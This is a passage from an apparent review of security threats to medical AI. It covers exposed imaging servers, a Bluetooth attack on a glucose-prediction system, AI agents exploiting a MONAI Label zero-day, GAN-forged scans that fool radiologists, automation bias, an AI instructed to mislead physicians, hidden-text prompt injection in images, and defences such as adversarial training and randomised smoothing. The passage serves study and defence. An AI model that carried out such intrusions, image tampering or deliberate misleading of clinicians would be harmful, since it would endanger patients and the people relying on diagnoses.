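An outsider may not need to enter the building or trick anyone if an imaging server accepts connections from the internet. For their 2019 paper, Mirsky and colleagues ran a quick search on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers. AuntMinnie's *Unprotected image servers remain a global problem* describes two earlier scans of the whole internet. The most detailed recent count is in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* by Huq and Alves of the security company TrendAI, who also used Shodan.

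| Date | Exposed DICOM servers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2,774 addresses, of which 719 accepted outside connections | AuntMinnie |
| 2016 | 2,773 addresses, of which 804 accepted outside connections | AuntMinnie |
| 2019 | 1,849 | Mirsky and colleagues |
| 2023 | More than 3,800 | An earlier study that Huq and Alves cite |
| November–December 2025 | 3,627 | Huq and Alves |

The researchers used different methods, so the apparent doubling since 2019 may partly reflect more thorough searches. Decoy servers, which security researchers set up to study attackers, can also inflate the numbers. Huq and Alves tried to exclude decoys and checked that each server's reply matched known DICOM software.

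The number of servers that accept connections from strangers has probably grown. In 2016, 804 addresses did so. In late 2025, about 3,611 of the 3,627 servers (99.56 percent) accepted a connection that used a default name instead of the server's own. If the two tests are roughly equivalent, the number more than quadrupled in nine years. The percentages are not comparable, because the 2016 total included many addresses that refused connections, while Huq and Alves counted only servers that gave a valid DICOM reply.

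Only five of the servers used the network port reserved for encrypted DICOM traffic, although others may have encrypted their traffic on a different port. Another 321 ran a 2009 version of an image viewer.

A separate count of British systems supports these figures. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports that more than 30 systems in the UK answered DICOM requests on the standard port. Huq and Alves list 75 British servers on all ports. Worldwide, 44 percent of their servers used the standard port, and the same share of the British servers would be 33.

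The contents of these servers are less clear. Neither company tried to open patient records, and Huq and Alves could identify only 334 organisations, which included universities and government bodies as well as hospitals. Some of the servers may hold only test images. Huq and Alves also found no scanners directly on the internet, and inferred from the way DICOM works that there were scanners behind the servers.

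An open server may let a stranger search for patients, download their images or upload new ones. To change a classifier's finding, the stranger would have to replace a stored image before the classifier received it, or upload an altered one under the patient's name without anyone noticing the duplicate. Nobody has counted how many exposed servers send images to a classifier, so the totals measure only how many imaging systems have poor security. Only some of those systems, perhaps very few, would let an outsider control a diagnosis.

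### Devices that supply a model with data

Some medical models get their inputs from other companies' devices that patients use at home. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, examined 20 of the 521 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had approved by late 2022. The 20 devices covered 13 medical fields and included hospital and home products, some sold as software alone and some with their own hardware.

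For each product, the researchers identified the type of model it used, looked for published attacks on that type, and estimated the worst harm a false output could cause. They then considered whether known flaws in connected devices would let an attacker deliver a false input. Manufacturers' public summaries did not always describe the model. For a product that finds lesions in colonoscopy video, the researchers assumed it used a convolutional neural network because a published system for the same task did.

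Elnawawy and colleagues concluded that most of the models were vulnerable to attacks at inference, but they caution that a published attack on a type of model does not prove that a particular product using it is vulnerable. The result was almost inevitable, since researchers have published attacks on most common types of model. Their observations about how people use the products are more informative. Healthy and sick patients vary so much that a clinician may not recognise a false result, especially in an emergency or a rare procedure, when there may be no earlier measurements for comparison. At home, there is often no clinician to check the result.

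In a case study, Elnawawy and colleagues attacked a blood glucose management system for people with diabetes. A glucose meter sends readings over Bluetooth to a phone app, which passes them to a model in the cloud. The model predicts the patient's glucose level 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The system uses the prediction to recommend an insulin dose, and can send the dose directly to an insulin pump. The researchers assumed that the pump and the cloud server were secure, and showed that an attacker could still change the model's output by using a known flaw in the Bluetooth connection to alter the readings.

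The scenario was based on an approved app whose model is undisclosed, so the attack targeted a published method of predicting glucose instead of a commercial product. The system recommends treatment rather than making a diagnosis, but a home heart monitor that sends its recordings to a remote classifier has the same structure and could have the same weakness.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 75 milligrams per decilitre, so low that an insulin injection would be dangerous. An attacker changes the reading to 220, and the app recommends insulin. This requires no knowledge of the model, which responds correctly to a false measurement, just as an image classifier might correctly read an X-ray from the wrong patient. But the software might reject a jump from 75 to 220 within a few minutes as implausible. A careful attacker would look for an adversarial input, in this case a series of small, plausible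 changes that together push the prediction as far as possible. Such an input is easier to design if the attacker also knows when the patient last ate or took insulin.

Elnawawy and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of assessing each device separately. A seemingly minor flaw that lets an outsider read data from a phone or an insulin pump becomes serious when the outsider can also alter the meter's readings. The app's manufacturer can't easily test for such combinations, because patients choose their own equipment. The app in the scenario works with nine models of continuous glucose monitor and every approved ordinary glucose meter.

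In this scenario, the attacker wants to injure a particular person, a motive few people have. Because Bluetooth has a short range, the attacker or a device they control would usually have to be near the victim. Attacks on home devices for money would more likely come from patients, who control the equipment and don't need to exploit a flaw in it.

### The MONAI Label intrusion

In a campaign that began on 8 September 2026 and lasted about 48 hours, AI agents took over a university server through MONAI Label, an open-source program that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. Amazon's security researchers published an account of the attack on 20 November. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attacker gave the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to gain the ability to run commands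 there.

Most of the agents' attempts failed. They spent about 16 hours on one university's database without success, and tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords on another machine. On the third target they found MONAI Label. They mapped the program's interface and found that its upload function did not properly check where it saved files. About 11 minutes after they began mapping, they were writing files to the server. IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026) reports that Amazon was highly confident the flaw had been unknown, because Amazon found no earlier mention of it in the project's records or in vulnerability databases.

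The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) adds that in a later session, the agents used the same flaw to run their own code on the server with the highest privileges, which gave them full control of the machine. The operator then directed them to a second university's network that ran the same software. Amazon believes the attacker had broken into it in the same way, but has not confirmed this. It links the campaign to China with moderate confidence, based on the language and time zone of the prompts and the choice of targets.

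The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. MONAI Label does not require users to log in by default, so anyone who could reach the server over a network could exploit the flaw. The developers corrected the source code on 19 October but did not release a corrected version until 22 November, about 11 weeks after the campaign began. According to Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026), that version is 0.8.6, and version 0.8.8 followed on 25 November to fix two more critical flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the original flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November and gave federal civilian agencies three days to act. Updating prevents further use of these flaws but does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

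MONAI Label is research software, and no altered diagnosis was reported. The attacker was interested in university servers, and the agents seem to have come across a medical program by chance. With full control of the machine, the agents could have changed any scans or labels stored on it. If a team had later trained a model on the altered files, that would have been data poisoning. Patients' findings could have changed only if the model went into clinical use.

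The intrusion still matters for hospitals because it shows how quickly AI agents can learn to attack an unfamiliar program. Hospital networks contain many specialist programs that few security experts have examined. Attackers used to need time and skill to study each one, which probably protected some of them. In this case, the operator chose the targets and the goal, and the agents worked out the method. They failed against a widely used database and a password-protected machine, but quickly broke into a little-known program that required no password. Agents could break into an obscure image-forwarding program with the same weaknesses just as quickly. The attacker would still have to devise an alteration that fooled the classifier, and would need a reason to do so.

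### Why a real case would be hard to confirm

Amazon discovered the campaign because the attacker had left the agents' control panel on the internet without a password. The panel contained the full history of prompts and results. A more careful attacker might have escaped notice, even after taking over a whole server.

An adversarial input would leave much less evidence. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no advanced attack of this kind in health care. To confirm a case, someone would have to notice that a finding was wrong, suspect tampering instead of an ordinary mistake, obtain the exact file the classifier received, and show that somebody had altered it on purpose. If each step had a 30 percent chance of happening, investigators would confirm fewer than 1 percent of attacks.

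An intruder could hide a small number of suppressed marks among a diagnostic AI's ordinary mistakes. The mammography triage product described by Innolitics misses about 156 of every 1,000 suspicious examinations, and by chance alone that number would typically vary by about 11 between groups of that size. If an intruder suppressed ten marks, the number of misses would rise to about 166, which nobody could distinguish from normal variation. If the intruder suppressed 100, it would rise to about 256, and a hospital that checked its results would know that something was wrong, although it would probably suspect a software fault first.

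The evidence that remains depends on where the attacker altered the image. If an intruder changed only the classifier's copy, investigators could compare it with the original in the PACS, but only if the hospital or the manufacturer had kept the altered copy. If the alteration happened before the image reached the archive, as it could have in the CT scanner test, there may be no original. A clinic that photographs a mole and alters the picture before submitting it can delete the first version. Mirsky and colleagues observe that hospital security policies focus more on who may see patient data than on whether the data are intact. Access logs can therefore record who opened an image without recording whether its pixels changed.

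Public databases are not designed to find these cases either. CISA's catalogue lists software flaws that attackers have exploited, but a classifier that misreads an altered image may be running exactly as its developers wrote it, so the attack might not be listed. AI incident databases are broader, but their categories can mislead. Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (2026) covers a malicious attack involving medical AI software, but the AI in the incident was the attacker's tool and no diagnostic model made an error. Someone counting entries by keyword could easily mistake it for an attack on a classifier. A hospital that investigated a false finding might also record it as a diagnostic error or a product malfunction, without using the word "adversarial".

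A simple calculation shows how little an absence of confirmed cases would prove. Suppose that attackers have run *n* separate campaigns, and that each has a chance *d* of public confirmation. The probability that none has come to light is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If each campaign had a 10 percent chance of being discovered, 30 campaigns would all stay hidden only about 4 percent of the time, so an empty record would be good evidence that there had been fewer than 30. If the chance were 1 percent, an empty record would be good evidence only that there had been fewer than about 300, and if it were 0.1 percent, fewer than about 3,000. Nobody has measured this chance, and it surely differs between kinds of attack.

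A lack of recorded cases would be evidence mainly against large, crude attacks, which are easier to detect. A universal perturbation that made a hospital's classifier call every X-ray normal would cause a sudden fall in positive findings, and a single employee could expose a dishonest clinic that altered hundreds of claims. An attacker who changed one result for one patient would be much harder to notice. A lack of cases could also mean that attackers have had little reason to try, because payers seldom let a classifier decide a claim and fraudsters have easier methods. In that case, attacks could become more common once more money depended on the findings, even if the classifiers and hospital networks did not change.

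## Studies of whether clinicians notice manipulated images and wrong AI advice

Whether a doctor notices an AI error caused by a manipulated image depends on what the attacker changed. Where software only assists, a doctor reads the same image, so a common reply to warnings about adversarial inputs is that the doctor will catch the error. A faint perturbation does not visibly change the image. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, suggest that experts may catch such attacks easily, because the AI's output contradicts what the image plainly shows.

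But an attacker can also change the medical content, so that the image shows a tumour the patient doesn't have, or healthy tissue in place of a real tumour. A careful doctor who trusts that image will make the same mistake about the patient as the classifier.

### How CT-GAN fills in part of a scan

Mirsky and colleagues, who intercepted scans in a hospital's radiology department, built CT-GAN to change what such scans show. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. As the discriminator gets better at detecting fakes, the generator learns to produce more convincing ones.

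CT-GAN uses this method to fill in a missing piece of a picture. The program picks a spot in the lung, cuts out a small box of tissue around it and blanks the centre. The generator then fills the hole, using the surrounding tissue as a guide, so a false tumour can attach to the lung wall or an airway as real ones often do. The program adds grain to match the rest of the scan and pastes the box back. The blanked cube contains 4,096 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), whereas a full lung scan can contain 157 million. Nearly all of the anatomy is still the patient's own, so checking that the scan belongs to the right person would probably not reveal the change.

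The generator's training determines what appears in the hole. Mirsky and colleagues trained one generator only on nodules 10 to 16 millimetres across, so it always produces a large nodule, a rounded growth that may be cancer. They trained the other on harmless nodules under 3 millimetres, so it produces tissue that looks healthy. The scans came from a free public collection of 888, and each GAN trained for 26 hours on a single graphics card.

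For comparison, the researchers tested a cruder method, using a program to paste ready-made tumours into ten healthy scans. They mixed these with ten scans of real cancers. A radiologist identified all ten forgeries, which had cut-off airways and mismatched grain, but also called three of the real scans fake.

### Three radiologists and 100 scans

Mirsky and colleagues gave three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, 70 altered scans and 30 authentic ones. In the first trial, the radiologists diagnosed 80 scans without knowing about the tampering. Thirty had cancer added, 30 had cancer removed, and 20 were authentic. According to the paper's headline figures, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99 percent of the patients with added tumours and declared 94 percent of those with removed tumours healthy. The count by patient is slightly lower for removals, at 81 of 90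 readings, or 90 percent. The radiologists made almost no mistakes on the authentic scans, so the alterations caused the errors, not poor reading.

None of the clinicians suspected tampering. One noticed some noise where a tumour had been, but the others reported nothing unusual. They thought that a third of the added tumours called for immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all needed some follow-up.

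In the second trial, the researchers explained the attack and asked the same radiologists to look for fake and removed nodules in 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60 percent of the patients with added cancers and 87 percent of those with removed ones, though the paper's results section gives these figures as 70 and 90 percent. The three radiologists read only five scans of each type, for a total of 15 readings per type. Even if those readings were independent, a result of 60 percent would be compatible with a true rate from about 36 to 80 percent. The warning did not solve the problem, but the trial is too small to establish how much it helped.

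The researchers also tested a lung cancer screening model that had won a competition with a $1 million prize. They write that the alterations fooled it every time. It found cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours, but their table shows that it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans with tumours removed. In the scans with added tumours, the model arguably read the images correctly, as the radiologists did.

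Mirsky and colleagues argue that adding more radiologists would probably not have changed the result, because the three in the study agreed closely. That is doubtful, since agreement among three people is weak evidence of how much a whole profession varies. The radiologists also had the unusually narrow task of finding nodules larger than 3 millimetres, apparently without earlier scans or medical notes. In a hospital, an earlier scan might show a tumour that is missing from the new one even though the patient had no treatment, which would puzzle any doctor. A biopsy of an added tumour would find no cancer. A removed tumour is more dangerous when the patient has no earlier scan, because a normal result gives doctors little reason to look again.

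### Altered mammograms

Zhou and colleagues ran a larger test on mammograms. They trained a classifier to detect breast cancer, then used GANs to insert cancerous tissue into healthy images and remove it from diseased ones. The alterations changed the classifier's answer on 251 of the 363 images (69.1 percent) it had originally read correctly. Removing cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases and adding it in 209 of 319. The classifier was mediocre even on unaltered images, with an AUROC of 0.82, and missed 30 of the 74 that showed cancer. On the altered images, its AUROC measured against the patients' true diagnoses fell to 0.06, close to a complete reversal.

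Five breast imaging specialists then judged whether images were real or fake, without knowing that half were altered. For training, they looked at 100 examples, each showing a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between them, with no further explanation. They then judged a new set. The table gives the percentages of altered images and of real images that each radiologist identified correctly.

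| Radiologist's experience | Fakes spotted before training | Fakes spotted after | Real images recognised before | Real images recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29 | 30 | 94 | 85 |
| 13 years | 51 | 65 | 65 | 49 |
| 12 years | 35 | 51 | 100 | 97 |
| 7 years | 71 | 70 | 94 | 95 |
| Under 1 year | 44 | 27 | 61 | 65 |

Of the five radiologists, only the one with 12 years of experience clearly benefited from the training. The one with 13 years caught more fakes but rejected about half of the real images, so her overall accuracy did not improve. The newest radiologist got worse. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training showed promise, which is a favorable reading of these results. Longer training with a teacher might work better. Experience did not predict who would do well, since the most senior radiologist caught the fewest fakes before training.

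False alarms would matter more in practice than in the experiment. After training, the best radiologist in the study caught 70 percent of fakes and wrongly suspected 5 percent of real images. If one mammogram in 10,000 were altered, an equally accurate radiologist would raise about 500 false alarms for every 10,000 mammograms and have a 70 percent chance of catching the altered one, which works out to roughly 700 false alarms for each fake found. Zhou and colleagues think the cost of investigating false alarms may be acceptable, but it would be hard to justify at that rate.

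The study did not ask the radiologists for a diagnosis, so it can't show how many patients they would have misdiagnosed. The radiologists also saw images at roughly half the original width and height, because GANs of the time tended to fail at full size. Two of them also judged even smaller versions. One spotted about twice as many fakes at the lower resolution, while the other spotted fewer.

### X-rays that an AI model generates

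Forgers no longer need to train a GAN. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues in which 17 radiologists from six countries looked at real X-rays and ones generated by ChatGPT. The researchers at first asked them only to rate the images' technical quality. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports that 7 of the 17 realised that some images were artificial. Once the radiologists knew that fakes were included, they classified 75 percent of the images correctly on average, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58 to 92 percent. Years of experience again made no difference, though specialists in bones and joints did better than their colleagues.

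An X-ray generated from text alone doesn't show a real patient, so comparing it with an earlier image of the supposed patient could expose it. A forger can avoid this by modifying a genuine X-ray. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, gave two commercial image generators either a written description of a disease or the same description with a real, normal chest X-ray to modify. Four radiologists recognised 56.1 percent of the images made from text alone as fake, but only 34.0 percent of those based on a real X-ray. For modified X-rays from the more convincing generator, the figure was 30.2 percent. The radiologists wrongly called 7.6 percent of real images fake.

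Radiologists did better when they had a real image for comparison. The researchers took the modified X-rays that each radiologist had missed and showed them again, each next to a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists then picked out the fake in 79 percent of pairs for one generator and 84 percent for the other. These results should be judged against the 50 percent expected from guessing, because the radiologists knew that one image in each pair was fake.

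Wang and colleagues warn that someone could turn their own normal X-ray into evidence of illness for an insurance or disability claim. Their experiment resembles that situation quite closely, since an insurer's reviewer may receive one image with a description and nothing to compare it with. In one respect, fakes were easier to spot in the experiment than in real life, because four-fifths of the images were fake and a reviewer who expects genuine claims would probably be less suspicious. But nobody checked whether the generated images showed the described disease correctly, and a fraudster would need to convince a doctor or classifier that the image shows the disease as well as that it is real.

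### When only the AI is wrong

An attacker who uses faint perturbations leaves the doctor with better evidence. For instance, when a clinician reviewed X-rays that Pal and colleagues had altered with a diffusion model, the diagnosis usually stayed the same, so a doctor who ignored the classifier would usually have been right. But doctors don't ignore it, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when other information contradicts it, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

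In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists follow wrong AI advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

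A newer study tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median sensitivity (the share of cancers a radiologist finds) fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly gave no warning. They also looked at fewer places and for less time. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), which attributes the study to Taib and colleagues, reports that false alarms did much less harm because the radiologists usually recognised them as wrong.

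On those figures, if an attacker hid 100 cancers from the AI, a typical radiologist would still find 39 of them, compared with 71 without any AI. Radiologists therefore offer some protection against manipulated output, but it also makes them miss cancers they would have found alone. The result also suggests that attackers would have more success hiding disease than inventing it.

That may not hold for less experienced doctors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. Nine readers are too few to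 establish how much experience protects against false alarms, but a hospital where trainees read scans at night has some reason to worry about such errors.

Warning doctors about AI errors has had mixed results. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* cites a finding by Bernstein and colleagues that radiologists are less influenced by wrong results if they have had suitable training and expect mistakes. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes experiments on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

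Explanations from the AI may not help either. In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in Bihorac's *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (2026), 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore it. Bihorac also describes a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers, and then worked through six written cases. Those who could consult an AI with errors in three of its suggestions scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those with accurate advice. In one case, the AI supported a false diagnosis by citing a test result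 that the physicians had never received. Every participant took the course, so the trial can't show whether the training reduced the effect of the wrong advice.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians do notice wrong AI advice. Many European screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader was more likely to correct a wrong first opinion from AI than one from a colleague, with about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision. This is a safeguard, but the AI in this study also made more false alarms, and final accuracy was lower with an AI first reader (80.8 percent) than with a human one (85.0 percent). The result suggests that how a hospital organises the work can matter as much as the doctors' skill. A second reader who treats the AI's opinion as one to check may behave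 differently from a radiologist who reads with its marks already on the screen.

None of these studies used adversarial inputs. The wrong advice came from ordinary AI errors or from the researchers. Its source makes little difference to a doctor who sees only the output, but attackers can choose their cases. An attacker who tried to hide a completely collapsed lung would probably fail because the disease is obvious. Hiding a small, early cancer would be more likely to work, and in the insurance scenario of Finlayson and colleagues, a clinic picks borderline moles for this reason.

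The laboratory setting could bias the results in either direction. Dratsch's system was wrong in 30 percent of the later cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Doctors who saw that many errors at work would soon lose trust in the system, so the experiment may exaggerate their reliance on it. But doctors may check a system less carefully after it has been right for months, and then a rare manipulated result could do more harm than in the experiment. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists may also unconsciously change how readily they call an image suspicious when a set contains more cancers than usual, as most test sets do. Volunteers also know that their answers will not affect a patient.

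### An AI with instructions to mislead

The largest effect comes from an experiment that used a conversational AI instead of a classifier. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive treatment of brain injuries and other neurological emergencies. The physicians made a series of decisions on anonymised cases with the AI's help. Each used two versions of the same model. One was instructed to steer them towards the correct option, and the other towards a harmful option that an expert panel had identified. The physicians did not know this.

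With the helpful version, the physicians made harmful decisions at 2 percent of the targeted decision points. With the misleading version, they did so at 49 percent, and their share of correct decisions fell from 83 to 25 percent. In the remaining 26 percent, they avoided the planned harm but did not choose the correct option. Of the 225 physicians, 190 made at least one harmful decision with the misleading AI, compared with 21 with the helpful one. Of those 190, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians in the study said they suspected systematic manipulation. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected.

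The sample is much larger than in most of the imaging studies, and the participants were working in their own field. But the researchers steered the AI through its instructions, without altering an image or any other input. The AI could also give reasons and answer doubts in conversation, whereas a classifier returns a score or a mark on an image. A false score is probably less persuasive, so the 49 percent should not be applied to diagnostic classifiers. The study also compared two versions of the AI, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done on their own.

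Barrit's experiment is more relevant to vision-language models. Clusmann and colleagues showed that words hidden in a medical image can act as instructions to such a model, and an outsider might use them to make the model generate arguments for a false diagnosis. Barrit's experiment did not test this. The hidden words would also have to keep affecting the model's answers throughout a conversation, which is harder than changing one answer.

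### The legal risk of overruling the AI

A doctor who notices that the AI is wrong may still hesitate to overrule it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with mock jurors. More than 1,300 people took part (Medicine@Brown, 2025). They read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9 percent sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7 percent in the lung case. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, about half did, according to *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025).

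The AI was right in these disagreements, but a doctor can't know that when deciding. If an attacker forces a false alarm, a radiologist who sees nothing wrong has to consider how a jury would view the decision if the alarm turned out to be real. The legally safe response is to order another scan, so a false alarm can cost money and frighten a patient even when the doctor doesn't believe it. Bernstein raises this concern about defensive medicine in general. With a false negative, the radiologist has less legal reason to look twice, because a jury may be more lenient about a missed cancer if the AI missed it too.

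When jurors learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third in the case where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed. Bettelheim reports that error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. The jurors were volunteers responding to short written cases, and there are few real precedents to compare their reactions with. A real jury would hear expert witnesses and both sides' lawyers, and might learn that someone had tampered with the image, a possibility that no experiment included.

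Whether radiologists read a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how jurors judge them. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. Penn State reports that jurors were almost 50 percent more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than if the radiologist had read it both before and after. Reading the scan first would also let the radiologist form an opinion before a manipulated output could influence it. But this takes time, and hospitals often buy the software to save time. It also doesn't protect against a scan that itself shows a false tumour.

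## Tests of technical defences

Clinicians miss many manipulated images and often follow wrong AI advice, so hospitals and insurers also need protection that doesn't depend on someone noticing. Some technical defences make the model harder to fool. Others check each input for signs of tampering, or stop anyone from secretly altering a file between the scanner and the classifier. In laboratory tests, defences that change the model or check inputs have often performed very well until someone designed an attack specifically against them.

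### Training the model on attacked images

Adversarial training teaches a model the correct answers for altered images, as Hirano and colleagues did to counter universal perturbations. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, express this as a min-max problem. In simplified form, the developer looks for the weights *θ* that achieve

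min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*( *f*(*x* + *δ*), *y* ) ].

*S* is the set of permitted alterations, such as those that change no pixel by more than three grey levels out of 255. *L* is the loss, and *y* is the correct finding. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which the training software solves approximately by running PGD on each image. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even on the attacked images. If an X-ray has a loss of 0.1 but PGD can raise it to 2.3, adversarial training adjusts the weights to reduce the 2.3 rather than the 0.1 that ordinary training would reduce. The software has to compute new attacks after each adjustment because the weights have changed.

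Rodriguez and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, skin images and cross-sectional scans of the retina, using ResNet networks with 8 to 50 layers. The table shows the percentage of images that the smallest and largest of these networks classified correctly. The attacks used PGD with full access to the model, and the limits on their size are apparently given in grey levels.

| Images and attack limit | Network | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, attacked images |
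|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 10 levels | ResNet-8 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 82.1 |
| Chest X-ray, 10 levels | ResNet-50 | 96.9 | 89.9 | 61.1 |
| Skin, 1 level | ResNet-8 | 95.5 | 88.1 | 82.4 |
| Skin, 1 level | ResNet-50 | 95.2 | 89.6 | 74.9 |
| Retinal scan, 4 levels | ResNet-8 | 95.5 | 78.1 | 47.3 |
| Retinal scan, 4 levels | ResNet-50 | 95.2 | 88.7 | 68.0 |

The paper gives identical accuracies for skin images and retinal scans after ordinary training, for all four ResNets. This is probably a copying error, so it is uncertain how much the defence reduces accuracy for one of the two image types.

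On chest X-rays, adversarial training caused ResNet-50 to make about 70 more errors per 1,000 unaltered images, and these errors occur whether or not anyone attacks. The ordinary model got almost all attacked images wrong, and adversarial training prevented about 600 errors per 1,000 of them. It therefore reduced total errors only if attackers altered more than about one image in ten. An insurer might accept the extra errors if the attacked claims were especially expensive, but a hospital that expects few attacks would harm more patients than it protected by using adversarial training.

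A simpler network may resist attacks better without being less accurate. After ordinary training, a network with only five convolutional layers was as accurate as ResNet-50 on unaltered X-rays. When PGD could change each pixel by one grey level, the simple network classified 88.4 percent of X-rays correctly, compared with 0.8 percent for ResNet-50. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that medical teams without security expertise choose the smallest model that performs well enough. This is sensible, although an attack tailored to the small network might narrow the gap.

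Adversarial training can also improve a classifier's results on altered images while making it worse on ordinary ones. Carey, in *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks*, describes work by Degan Hao, Shandong Wu and colleagues on 4,346 mammograms. They trained a breast cancer classifier on images that a GAN had altered to look positive or negative. Its AUROC on altered images rose to 0.999, but on ordinary images it fell from 0.668 to 0.412, which is worse than chance. The researchers call this label leakage. The classifier had probably learned to recognise traces of the GAN that gave away the correct label, instead of signs of cancer. A revised method gave an AUROC of about 0.63 on both kinds of image, which is too low for a useful product.

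In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) report that adversarial training on skin images cut successful attacks by 58 percent but also cut accuracy on clean images by 12 percent. They don't state how strong the attacks were, so the figures are hard to compare with the others.

### Guarantees from random noise

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, because a better attack may succeed where PGD failed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many defences of this general kind. Randomised smoothing is an alternative backed by a mathematical proof. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common finding. The proof shows that an attacker's small alteration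 cannot overturn a clear majority, because it barely changes the noisy copies as a group.

For a classifier with two possible findings, the result cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than

*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, and *p* is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning finding. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With *σ* = 0.5, a share of 84 percent gives a radius *R* of about 0.5, and a share of 97.7 percent gives about 1.0. The software can only estimate *p* from a sample, often of thousands of copies, so it uses a cautious lower estimate and gives no answer when the vote is too close. The proof covers every alteration within the radius, including alterations made by attackers who know exactly how the defence works.

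More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a *σ* of 0.5 typically changes each value by about half the range. On everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer for 49 percent of images at a radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67 percent. At a radius of 3, they could guarantee only 12 percent, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44 percent.

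The radius measures the total size of an alteration, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A radius of 1 therefore allows an attacker to change one pixel value by 255 grey levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. A typical research image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is about 388. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, a radius of 1 allows

255 / 388 ≈ 0.66 grey levels per value.

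In *PromptSmooth*, Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues applied smoothing to medical vision-language models. Retraining such models to cope with noise takes a lot of computing power, so they left the models unchanged and adjusted only the numbers that represent the accompanying text prompt. Each cell in the last three columns gives ordinary accuracy, then the percentage of images with a guaranteed correct answer.

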